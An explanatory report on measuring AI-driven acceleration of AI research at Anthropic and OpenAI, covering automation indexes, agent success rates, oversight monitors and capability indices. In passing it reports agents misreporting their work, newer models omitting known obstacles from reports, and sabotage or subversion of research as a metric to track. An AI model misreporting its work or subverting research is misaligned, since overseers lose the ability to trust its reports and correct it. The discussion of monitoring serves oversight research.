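A low exponent means that research depends mostly on chips, so even very productive researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments. The uplift needed to double overall progress also depends on how much of that progress comes from algorithms and how much from training. In the example of normal progress in Anthropic's policy, the two contribute equally, so with an exponent of 0.55 the required uplift is 7.4x. Greenblatt understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8x.

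Anthropic appeared to assume a far higher figure. In the system card for Mythos Preview, it estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40x if it meant the 4x from the poll. On Greenblatt's central assumptions, a 40x uplift would make progress more than five times as fast. Doubling progress would require 40x only if the exponent were about 0.25, which is below the bottom of his range. Anthropic may have meant only that its informal poll would have to reach 40 before progress doubled, but then the comparison depends on how its staff answer polls. A company that uses such a figure to judge how far it is from a threshold should publish the reasoning behind it.

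Kwa finds even the modest estimates alarming, because Anthropic's threshold counts only the acceleration that comes from AI. The company's computing power was tripling every year when he wrote. If it grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5x, research would be about five times as fast according to the formula, but AI's own contribution would have only just reached a factor of two. The formula doesn't account for discoveries tending to become harder as a field advances, so part of that gain would only maintain the old pace.

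These numbers can be roughly checked against METR's finding in November that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. On Greenblatt's central assumptions, a doubling caused entirely by AI corresponds to an uplift of about 5x, less than half of what staff reported in October. An uplift of 12x would have made progress almost three times as fast, which is at the top of METR's range. Greenblatt's spring guess of 1.55x gives a speed-up of 1.18, and Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). His guess may have been right when he made it, since Anthropic trained several stronger models over the summer. Otherwise, he underestimated either how much AI helps researchers or how much that help speeds up progress.

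## Anthropic's index of AI-led work

Kwa started from lines of code, which cover only part of a researcher's job. In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of all the actual work in the company's AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February. The meaning of this figure depends on a rating scale that Epoch AI had proposed in June.

### Epoch AI's task list

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks. Their standard source for these tasks in the United States is O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs. Its closest match to a researcher at an AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed is analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

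Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a much finer list for AI research alone, with over sixty tasks in six categories. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* summarises the categories as choosing research directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings. The list splits a task whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. It is also more detailed where tasks depend on research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI can do such tasks.

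Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Anthropic calls these automation levels AL0 to AL5.

| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI occasionally helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
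| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement |

One part of the list covers monitoring training runs, including catching and fixing problems. Suppose the error rate of a large run jumps overnight. At AL3, an engineer asks Claude to plot the last thousand steps, then check whether a bad batch of data caused the jump, then write a filter for that data. Claude does most of the searching and typing, but the engineer chooses each step and decides whether to restart the run.

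At AL4, she asks Claude to find out why the run is failing and propose a fix. Claude tests several explanations, writes the filter, tries it on a short copy of the run and recommends restarting from an earlier point. She looks at the evidence, perhaps asks for one more check, and approves the restart.

Real cases are less clear-cut. If the engineer sent Claude four messages along the way, a rater has to decide whether they amounted to close direction or occasional corrections. Epoch AI admits its own ratings are quite subjective and hopes someone will find a better way to make them.

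### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI R&D Claude does, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. To measure the first, Anthropic built a prototype R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal records of its work, including Slack messages and other documents, and placed the work on Epoch AI's scale. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

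This approach has an advantage over the staff polls because nobody has to guess how much time AI saved. The records also cover past months, so the company can use the same method for February and August.

In August, AI led 26% of the work, and over 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at AL3 or higher. So at least 64% was at AL3, and less than 10% was at AL2 or below. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that Claude "also collaborates" with staff on about 90% of their work, but that figure includes the 26% that AI led.

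Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5. By Mint's account, AL5 would require Claude to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement. Epoch AI's wording allows a little involvement, so some of the work that Anthropic rated AL4 might have qualified as AL5 under that wording.

### Weights

To turn thousands of ratings into one percentage, a company has to decide how much each task counts. Suppose a small team does five tasks in a week. The hours in the table add up to 100, and so do the importance points. The team's manager assigns the points based on how much each task affects the next model.

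| Task | Level | Hours | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a crashed data job | AL4 | 5 | 5 |
| Write plotting scripts | AL4 | 5 | 3 |
| Build the code for a new attention design | AL3 | 50 | 27 |
| Monitor the main training run | AL3 | 30 | 25 |
| Choose which idea gets the cluster next month | AL2 | 10 | 40 |

AI leads 40% of this work by number of tasks, 10% by hours and 8% by importance. The share of the work at AL3 or higher is 80% by number of tasks, 90% by hours and 60% by importance.

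Counting tasks is easiest, but the result depends on how the rater divides the work. If a rater recorded the data repair as four small jobs, AI would lead five of eight tasks, or 63%. Weighting by importance best suits a threshold for AI progress, but the importance points are one manager's opinion. Weighting by hours would probably make research look more automated than it is, if Owen's interviewees were right about planning.

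Hours are also ambiguous, because AI changes how long tasks take. Suppose writing evaluations used to take 50 of a team's 100 hours, and Claude now leads that work with two hours of human supervision. Measured by the old hours, Claude leads 50% of the team's work. Measured by the hours people spend today, it leads 4% (2 of 52 hours).

### The line between AL3 and AL4

The headline figure is also very sensitive to how strictly the grader separates AL3 from AL4, because so much of the work is near that line. A simple model gives each piece of work a true degree of automation that can fall between levels, and the grader rounds it to the nearest level, so 3.4 becomes AL3 and 3.6 becomes AL4. If the true degrees follow a bell curve with an average of 3.18 and a standard deviation of 0.5, then 26% of the work is above 3.5 and 91% is above 2.5, which fits both of Anthropic's August figures.

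A slightly more generous grader who drew the line at 3.4 would report 33% at AL4, while one who drew it at 3.6 would report 20%. Lowering the original line by a quarter of a level would give 44%, and raising it by the same amount would give 13%.

If the curve had the same width in February, that month's figure of under 1% corresponds to an average of no more than 2.34. The average would then have risen by a little over 0.8 of a level in six months. If it rose by the same amount in the next six months, the headline figure would reach about 85%. The rise from under 1% to 26% therefore doesn't show that automation sped up during those months, and neither would a rise to 85% by February 2027.

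The levels are only ranks, and nobody knows whether the step from AL3 to AL4 is as large as the step from AL2 to AL3. But any measure with a cut-off where many values cluster will behave roughly like this. The monthly share of work at each level is much more informative than the share at AL4 alone.

### Claude as the grader

According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic concedes that AI companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

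Claude might overrate its own contribution, but the written record can also mislead a grader. Agents write long summaries of what they have done, while an engineer's contribution may be a remark over lunch or a decision not to run something. A grader that sees only the written record could conclude that Claude led work that a person steered. Agents' accounts can also be misleading, as Owen and Bye found in InnovationEval. The records can also understate Claude's ability. If a cautious engineer directs every step, the work will look like AL3 even if Claude could have done it alone.

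Even if the grader is equally likely to misplace a task from either level, its errors inflate the share of work reported at AL4, because there is far more work at AL3 than at AL4. Suppose the true shares are 70% at AL3 and 20% at AL4, and the grader mistakes one in ten tasks at each level for the other. It moves 7% of all the work up to AL4 and only 2% down to AL3, so it reports 25% at AL4.

The February figure of under 1% at AL4 is somewhat reassuring. If the grader had wrongly promoted a tenth of AL3 work to AL4 then too, the figure could have been that low only if less than a tenth of all the work was at AL3. But the error rate could have grown since February if agents now write more of the records.

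Staff could check Claude's ratings by rating a random sample of their own projects without seeing Claude's scores, and Anthropic could publish how often the two agree. A model from another developer could rate the same records. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors, and says they will monitor metrics such as these. These evaluators would be in a good position to repeat the ratings.

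### Tasks that change

AI also changes which tasks exist. Chan and colleagues expect people's work to shift towards checking that experiments were designed and run properly. This shift had begun at Anthropic by mid-2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint there. Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that when one part of a process speeds up, the next slowest part limits the whole.

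New tasks can move the index in either direction, even when Claude's capability stays the same. Suppose a team has 100 hours' worth of work and Claude leads the 60 hours of coding, so its share is 60%. If people then spend 30 hours on review that didn't exist before, the share falls to 60 out of 130, or 46%. If agents also carry out 100 hours' worth of extra checks that nobody would have paid a person to do, the share rises to 160 out of 230, or 70%.

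Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem when shoppers change what they buy, and they can compare the cost of a fixed basket of goods with the cost of the current one. An automation index could likewise have one series for a fixed list of 2025 tasks and another for the company's current tasks. But the fixed list would go out of date. Epoch AI notes that AI systems may not need to do some human tasks, such as writing a memo to summarise key findings, if they can communicate with each other in other ways. Future systems might even make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

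### Why the share gives no speed-up

A reader's comment on Redwood Research's blog calls the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. That criticism is fair when the measure is used to estimate how much faster the work goes, but too harsh when it is used to track how far people have withdrawn from the work.

Suppose Claude leads 26% of a company's work, measured by the hours that work used to take. If people no longer spent any time on that 26%, output per researcher would rise by 35% (1/0.74), or by less if they had to supervise Claude. But a company where AI leads no work and halves the time every task takes would double its output with an AL4 share of zero. Much of the gain at Anthropic may come from the large share of work at AL3, which the headline figure excludes.

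The index is more useful for Anthropic's substitution test, which is whether models could replace all the research staff. At AL4, somebody still has to request the work, correct it and approve the result, so the work would stop without those people even if Claude led every task. Only AL5 on every task would amount to replacement, and Anthropic reports no work at AL5. For the acceleration test, the index can help show that AI contributed to faster progress, but Anthropic needs other evidence that progress has doubled.

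### How much supervision AL4 implies

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that the definition of AL4 doesn't require understanding. An engineer can approve Claude's fix for the training run because the error rate fell, without knowing why the fix worked.

According to Anthropic's oversight data, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked all their actions before execution. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system reviewed transcripts afterwards. Each week it flagged roughly 100,000 of them, or one to two per thousand, for further automated review, and about 50 reached a person.

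People saw something like one in every one to two million transcripts through this channel. Engineers also provide oversight by looking at what their own agents produce, and most of the transcripts were presumably routine. But such a low rate makes it hard to interpret "supervises" in the definition. A company could report a rising AL4 share while the human part of AL4 shrank to almost nothing, and the index would show this only if work moved to AL5.

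### Fourteen other metrics

Six months before the index appeared, Chan and colleagues had argued that no single number could track automation or its effects. They proposed fourteen metrics, so that the strengths of some could offset the weaknesses of others.

| Source of data | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI R&D tests; the same tests with AI alone, people alone and mixed teams; how often oversight systems catch a model told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in computation needed for a given performance |
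| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operational records | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work at different levels of oversight; incidents in which AI tried to subvert research |
| Company data | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company divides its computing power; computing's share of R&D spending; which actions AI may take without approval |

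Chan and colleagues give an example of reading two metrics together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while the defect rate of the AI's work rises, a company has much more reason to worry than if only one of these happens. Either change alone could have a harmless explanation, which the other metric can help rule out.

Time records would fill the largest gap in Anthropic's index, because they would show whether researchers spend the hours they save on choosing better experiments or on repairing Claude's output. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting them with automatic time-tracking software, though they note the privacy problems. They consider three other measures easier for companies to report: headcount, the division of computing power, and computing's share of spending. These are cruder, however. For example, computing's share of spending rises when a company buys more chips,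 whether or not AI has replaced anyone.

Anthropic already publishes several of the fourteen. Its system cards include scores on AI R&D tests and results of tests for misaligned behaviour, and its September post shows how it divided its computing power in a sample week in July. Safety work received about 6% of the computing power for all AI R&D and about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven R&D. Chan and colleagues worry that automation will help safety research less than capability research, so the higher figure is mildly encouraging. It doesn't settle the question, because computing power is an input to research and doesn't measure the results. Anthropic also cautions that some safety work depends more on human expertise than on computing power.

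Some of these numbers are commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them in confidence, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. Publishing only totals would protect trade secrets but also hide whether one company was far ahead of the rest.

### What value should trigger action

None of these metrics has a threshold at which a developer must act. *Comprehension Audits* observes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which publishes comparable data on its agents' research tasks, has proposed a value that would trigger limits.

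A trigger based on the index would be fragile. If Anthropic had promised to act when Claude led 30% of its research, a change of a tenth of a level in the grader's strictness could have determined whether that threshold was met in August. The paper also cites a survey of 25 AI researchers, many of them sceptical about clear red lines for automated research. One argued that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it relates to the runaway progress people fear. IFP, an American think tank, still proposes setting thresholds for particular automated research activities that are likely to pose severe risks. Exceeding a threshold would trigger incentives for companies to move resources elsewhere, for instance into new applications of existing AI. The proposal leaves the threshold values to later analysis.

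The audits paper suggests a different kind of trigger. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to a training recipe, and questions the people responsible for it without letting them use AI, much as in an oral thesis defence. The researchers must know the design, code and process thoroughly and be familiar with the findings, but they don't have to explain how a neural network works internally any better than the rest of the field can. If they fail, work on that piece stops until they fix the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's permission to release anything.

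An advantage of this audit is that a failure has an obvious meaning and remedy. But it measures whether people understand the research, not how much of it AI does or how fast it progresses. A laboratory whose rate of progress had doubled could pass every audit, so a developer would still need another way to tell whether it had crossed an acceleration threshold.

The method is also untested. The paper proposes a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the work of setting up access. With 22 audits, the chance of finding at least one failure is 90% if one piece of research in ten would fail, but only 20% if one in a hundred would. If the auditors found no gaps, they couldn't tell from the pilot whether the staff understood their work well or the questions were too easy.

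## OpenAI's records of its own research tasks

Anthropic's index measures how much of the work Claude leads, but not how often that work succeeds. OpenAI published estimates of success based on its researchers' sessions with coding agents in a report on 6 September 2026 and an update on 18 November. On 17 November, it announced that a model had reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement, apparently based on other tests.

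### From a session to a success rate

The tasks are whatever OpenAI's researchers asked their agents to do. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. An AI classifier estimates how long each task would take a person and looks for evidence of how the task turned out. The September success rates exclude tasks whose outcome remained uncertain and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

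Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training run loads its data so slowly. The classifier might estimate that the task would take a human three hours and find that the repaired run is faster, which counts as a success. If the researcher drops the project before anyone runs the new code, the classifier may find no outcome, and the task is left out of the success rate. If 30 tasks in 100 succeed, 35 fail and 35 have no clear outcome, the reported success rate is 46% (30 of 65), but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%.

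The human times are also estimates. If a classifier overestimates them by a factor of two, its "two-to-four-hour" tasks really take one to two hours. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used an automated pipeline to make similar estimates for users of OpenAI's Codex in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. By their estimates, the share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

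Agents' own reports could mislead the classifier too. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A classifier that relied on these reports would overcount successes, most of all for the newest models.

In September, OpenAI reported that people had to steer the agent at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. The main November figures count only tasks that an agent completed without any such intervention. This is stricter than the standard for a junior employee, who may ask what an ambiguous instruction means. But the September report doesn't distinguish quickly answering an agent's question from rescuing a failing attempt, which take very different amounts of a researcher's time.

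### Success by length and kind of work

Between March and October, agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person two to four hours. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

An agent that fails more than half the time can still save time if checking its work is quick. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, while instructing an agent and checking the result takes 45 minutes. If the agent fails, she does the task herself. At the March agents' 23% success rate, delegating takes her 3.06 hours on average, slightly longer than working without the agent. At the October agents' 46%, it takes her 2.37 hours, a saving of 21%.

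The average hides large differences between kinds of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, adds two categories to those in OpenAI's own summary:

| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
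| Writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users | 25% |

The broader categories in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* vary less, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

A high success rate doesn't necessarily mean that a company can leave the work to agents, because some failures do more damage than others. If an agent misses a fault in a large training run, the company may waste days of computing time, whereas a failed plotting script only has to be written again. Monitoring could therefore need more human supervision at a 79% success rate than some coding tasks do at 40%.

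### What researchers choose to delegate

Researchers decide which tasks to give an agent, and they presumably prefer tasks they expect it to finish. The success rates therefore cover only delegated tasks, which may be easier than the rest. Suppose a team has 100 three-hour tasks and delegates the 40 that look most suitable. At a 46% success rate, agents complete about 18 of the 100. If the team delegated 80 tasks and the success rate stayed the same, agents would complete about 37, but OpenAI's headline figure would not change.

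A change in the mix of tasks can also make agents appear to improve when they haven't. If agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference-code tasks, their combined success rate still rises from 30% to 46% when monitoring grows from about a tenth of the tasks to about four tenths. In OpenAI's September data, researchers' use of agents shifted somewhat in this direction. Agents produced mostly research and infrastructure code in January, but by August monitoring and technical help, the kinds of work agents do best, had grown notably. Grouping tasks by length doesn't remove the problem, because a three-hour monitoring task and a three-hour coding task go into the same group.

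Selection can also lower the success rate of an improving agent, because researchers who trust it with routine repairs may start giving it vaguer problems. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the figures don't isolate the effect of better models. OpenAI also updated its method between the two reports, so a reader can't simply join the September and November series.

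OpenAI could build a fixed set of past tasks by saving the code and instructions as they stood when a researcher made each request, then give the same tasks to every new model. To learn about work that nobody delegates, it could ask researchers to list their tasks for a week and assign a random tenth of those tasks to agents. Failed attempts would take some time, but delegating a tenth of one week's tasks would ask far less of researchers than METR asked of programmers who had to work without AI.

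### Whether reliable task length has grown

Ramez Naam, who wrote *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, first read OpenAI's September data as showing no growth in the length of tasks that agents could complete reliably. In November he made the milder claim that the length they could complete with 80% success had grown far more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied. His reading can be true even though the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled.

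A rough calculation shows why. It treats the two groups of tasks as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, and draws the kind of curve METR uses through both points.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at 50% success (calculated) | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
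| Task length at 80% success (calculated) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The task length at which agents succeed 50% of the time grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the length at 80% success hardly changed. Agents became much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones. Naam's own October figure for 80% success is also 16 minutes, but the exact match is a coincidence because he adjusted OpenAI's data upwards.

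The growth at 80% is too uncertain to show whether Naam was right to call it flat. If the March success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 12% instead of 13%, the calculated March length would be 17 minutes, slightly longer than October's. At 14%, it would be 9 minutes, and the length would have nearly doubled by October. With the same changes, the March length at 50% stays between 43 and 58 minutes, so the growth there is much clearer, provided that the mix of tasks stayed similar. Naam's comparison also begins in June, so it leaves out any improvement in the spring.

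Naam's measure is better for judging whether agents could replace researchers, because a company can't remove the person who checks the work if the agent fails one task in five. It is less suited to measuring uplift, since the researcher in the earlier example saves 21% of her time with an agent that fails most of the time. His criticism therefore counts against claims that agents can already do long research tasks alone, but not against OpenAI's claim that they are speeding up its research.

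### What agents cost and what staff would give up for them

OpenAI's researchers have been using agents much more. In mid-August, the median researcher used a little over $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. This rose to $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. The October rate would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from over $7,000 in August to $23,000 in October.

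These amounts are list prices, so OpenAI's actual costs may be much lower. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said the increase could also reflect a switch to more expensive models or changes in how agents behave. For example, an agent that tries a failing test 50 times uses more computation than one that fixes the fault right away.

Agents' running time has grown as quickly. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that agents work the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. By mid-October, over two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak times, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. Nobody can follow 16 agents closely, so a researcher running that many probably checks finished results more often than she directs each step.

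OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These questions measure how much of a resource people think they could lose before they would rather lose the agents. Such a trade is also easier to picture than a productivity multiplier, because most researchers know what it is like when a colleague leaves.

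If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, the agents make each person 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as productive. The answer about chips gives a lower figure of 1.34, which is the uplift needed to make up for losing 30% of a team's computing power in Greenblatt's formula for research speed, with an exponent of 0.55 for labour. Both answers give 1.67 if the exponent is 0.41, which is within the range he finds plausible. So the discrepancy may mean only that OpenAI's researchers consider chips more important than Greenblatt's central estimate implies.

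Both results are far below the averages from Anthropic's polls. Someone who believed that AI made her team 12 times as productive should be willing to give up 11 of every 12 colleagues to keep it. If she believed it made them four times as productive, she should be willing to give up three of every four. The companies, models and questions differ, but people quite possibly give lower estimates when they have to say what they would give up to keep AI.

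The trade was hypothetical, though. Respondents may also have imagined losing their least useful colleagues, which would make a 40% loss less serious than it sounds. And they had already reorganised their work around agents, so losing the agents for three months might disrupt a team more than adopting them had helped it.

### The automated research intern

In its September report, OpenAI claimed that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days". OpenAI set both this definition and the September 2026 deadline, and it also judged whether it had met them. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

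The definition is easier to meet than it first appears, because people choose the task, define it well and direct the work, and "can" doesn't specify how often the system must succeed. Extending the curves calculated above to a task of three eight-hour days gives unaided success rates of about 3% in March and 17% in October. These very rough extrapolations suggest that agents rarely finished such tasks alone when OpenAI made the claim. Agents may have succeeded much more often with help, which the definition allows.

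Other evidence in the September report fits the claim but doesn't prove it. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI's supply of computing power had also grown. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Posts in a main channel for technical help also declined. Answering questions that researchers used to take to another team is part of an experienced colleague's work, but an agent can do that without carrying a project for several days.

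Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had made a stronger claim even before GPT-6 Astra appeared. He said in The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors* that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. Companies also take on interns to train and recruit them, so he could be right about the tasks even if OpenAI still had good reason to hire interns.

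People continued to set research priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up very little of the text that agents produced. This probably understates how much planning agents did, since a decision takes far fewer words than a program, but interviews with staff suggest that agents did little of it. Researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra credited people with all the core ideas they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, staff who worked on post-training and safety monitoring gave the same answer, but those who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One reported coming up with the main idea but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

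According to TechRadar, OpenAI's researchers also found that agents struggled with research judgement, software quality and planning experiments, and that work that seemed finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. Anthropic's staff reported much the same weaknesses in Claude Opus 4.6. One pre-training researcher at OpenAI believed they were still better than the agents at choosing ideas, but had no confidence that this would last.

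### The High threshold

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July 2026, put all three GPT-5.6 models below the High threshold for AI self-improvement. On 17 November, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the threshold but its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, had not, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reports. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its first externally deployed model at this level, so it evidently hadn't rated GPT-6 Astra High in September. That description doesn't cover models OpenAI used only internally, so one of those may have reached the threshold earlier.

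Mowshowitz lists five tests from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Two belong to an initial stage:

- **Internal Research Debugging** gives the model code and logs from failed experiments at OpenAI and asks for the cause.
- **KernelGen 1P** asks for a small program that performs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version, with the same output.

The other three belong to a secondary stage:

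- **NanoGPT** measures how far the model can shorten the training of a small language model.
- **PostTrainBench Lite** gives it a limited budget to improve an existing model by training it further.
- **MLE-Bench Revised** is based on machine-learning competitions.

These are research-engineering tests with fixed goals, and they have the same weaknesses as the other suites. Debugging failed internal experiments is closest to daily work, because OpenAI's own staff had to deal with the faults. Mowshowitz called the jump in the NanoGPT score huge. He thought the tests were too limited to give a good picture by themselves, but sufficient together with staff's general experience of the model. Astra and Sol score close together on OpenAI's version of the capabilities index, so it would have been a poor basis for placing them on opposite sides of the threshold.

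None of the five tests uses the success rates or the trade-off survey from the research acceleration reports. OpenAI published the September report three days after GPT-6 Astra's system card, but the report doesn't mention the self-improvement threshold. OpenAI also didn't set a success rate or a level of spending that would count as High.

A poll in the November report comes much closer to the threshold, because it makes almost the same comparison. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. The result is clear despite the small sample, but it measures preference, not contribution. A researcher might prefer the model because it is available at any hour, even if a human engineer would contribute more over a year.

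A trial could better link the records to the threshold. For a month, some researchers would have a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, while others would have the new model. Senior staff would then judge the results without knowing who had used which. OpenAI has enough engineers to run a small trial, but it would have to start soon after a model became available, since researchers may be using the next one by the end of the month.

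OpenAI's Critical level is much further away on its best available measure of results. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's internal index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI measured a rise of 14 points a year at the frontier since late 2024. The two indices use different benchmarks, so the difference may not reflect an acceleration. Five times Epoch AI's rate would be 70 points a year.

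## METR's measurement of the pace of progress at Anthropic

OpenAI's index rose by 16.4 points in a year, but whether that is fast depends on how much models gained in earlier years. Anthropic's acceleration threshold requires this comparison because it depends on whether AI capabilities are improving at double their earlier rate. The comparison involves giving every model a score and a date, then checking how steeply the scores rose before and after some point. METR did this with Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Because this estimate is so close to the threshold, otherwise minor choices in the analysis can decide whether Anthropic has crossed it.

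### How a capabilities index works

Benchmarks saturate too quickly for any one of them to cover several years of progress, so an index joins many of them together. Anthropic's version, the AECI, combines its own internal benchmarks with public ones. hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes the underlying method as item response theory, which is also used for exams in which candidates answer different questions. The method gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*. In its simplest form, a model's expected score is:

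score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The number *a* determines how quickly scores rise as models improve.

Suppose *a* is 0.22 on every benchmark, so that a model's score rises from 50% to 90% when its capability rises by ten index points. Model A scores 50% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 130, so its capability is 130. Model B scores 90% on the same benchmark, so its capability is 140. Model B also scores 50% on a harder benchmark, which must therefore have a difficulty of 140. Model C is tested only on the harder benchmark and scores 90%, so its capability is 150. The index puts Models A and C 20 points apart, even though they were never tested on the same benchmark. A real index fits all the capabilities and difficulties at once, and it can be estimated even when many scores are missing.

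The estimate becomes unreliable when a model scores near the top of every benchmark. In this example, a rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.2 index points, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 3.2. One faulty question can then shift a model's index score by as much as several months of progress would. This matters for the AECI because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, a limitation METR acknowledges.

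The index also has no natural unit. The scores show that model C is better than model B, but whether the gap between them is as large as the gap between A and B depends on the analyst's assumptions about task difficulty. If the analyst spaces the hardest tasks further apart, recent models appear to have improved faster.

A laboratory can avoid the ceiling by measuring perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word of a text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. Perplexity can keep falling long after a benchmark has saturated. It also converts easily into effective compute, since an analyst can compare how much computation two training methods need to reach the same perplexity. But much recent progress comes from training models to solve problems after they have learned from text, which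 can make a model far more useful without lowering its perplexity.

### From scores to a speed-up

Suppose a company's best model gained 10 index points a year until October 2025 and 19 in the following year. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, so the company made almost two years of progress at the old rate in one year. If the last model's score is 4 points too high, the true ratio is 1.5. If the old rate was really 12 points a year, the ratio is 1.6. A year contains only a handful of models, so such errors don't average out well.

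An analyst who chooses the dividing date after looking at the scores can also mistake random variation for an acceleration. Epoch AI reduced this risk in its study of AI progress by fitting several kinds of curve to past data and checking how well each predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including its capabilities index and METR's time horizons. The acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

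Even a real increase may be a single jump. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised this possibility about Claude Mythos Preview, whose index score was far above the previous trend. If a company that normally gains 10 points a year makes eight months' progress in two months and then returns to its old pace, it gains 15 points that year. An analyst would measure a 1.5-fold speed-up that year and none the next. Analysts can tell whether the slope has changed only from the models that come after the jump.

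### What Anthropic had said

Before November, Anthropic had not publicly claimed that AI was doubling its progress. In April, when Mythos Preview appeared, the company said that AI was well short of doing so. This is compatible with the jump in the index, since a jump can have causes other than AI assistance.

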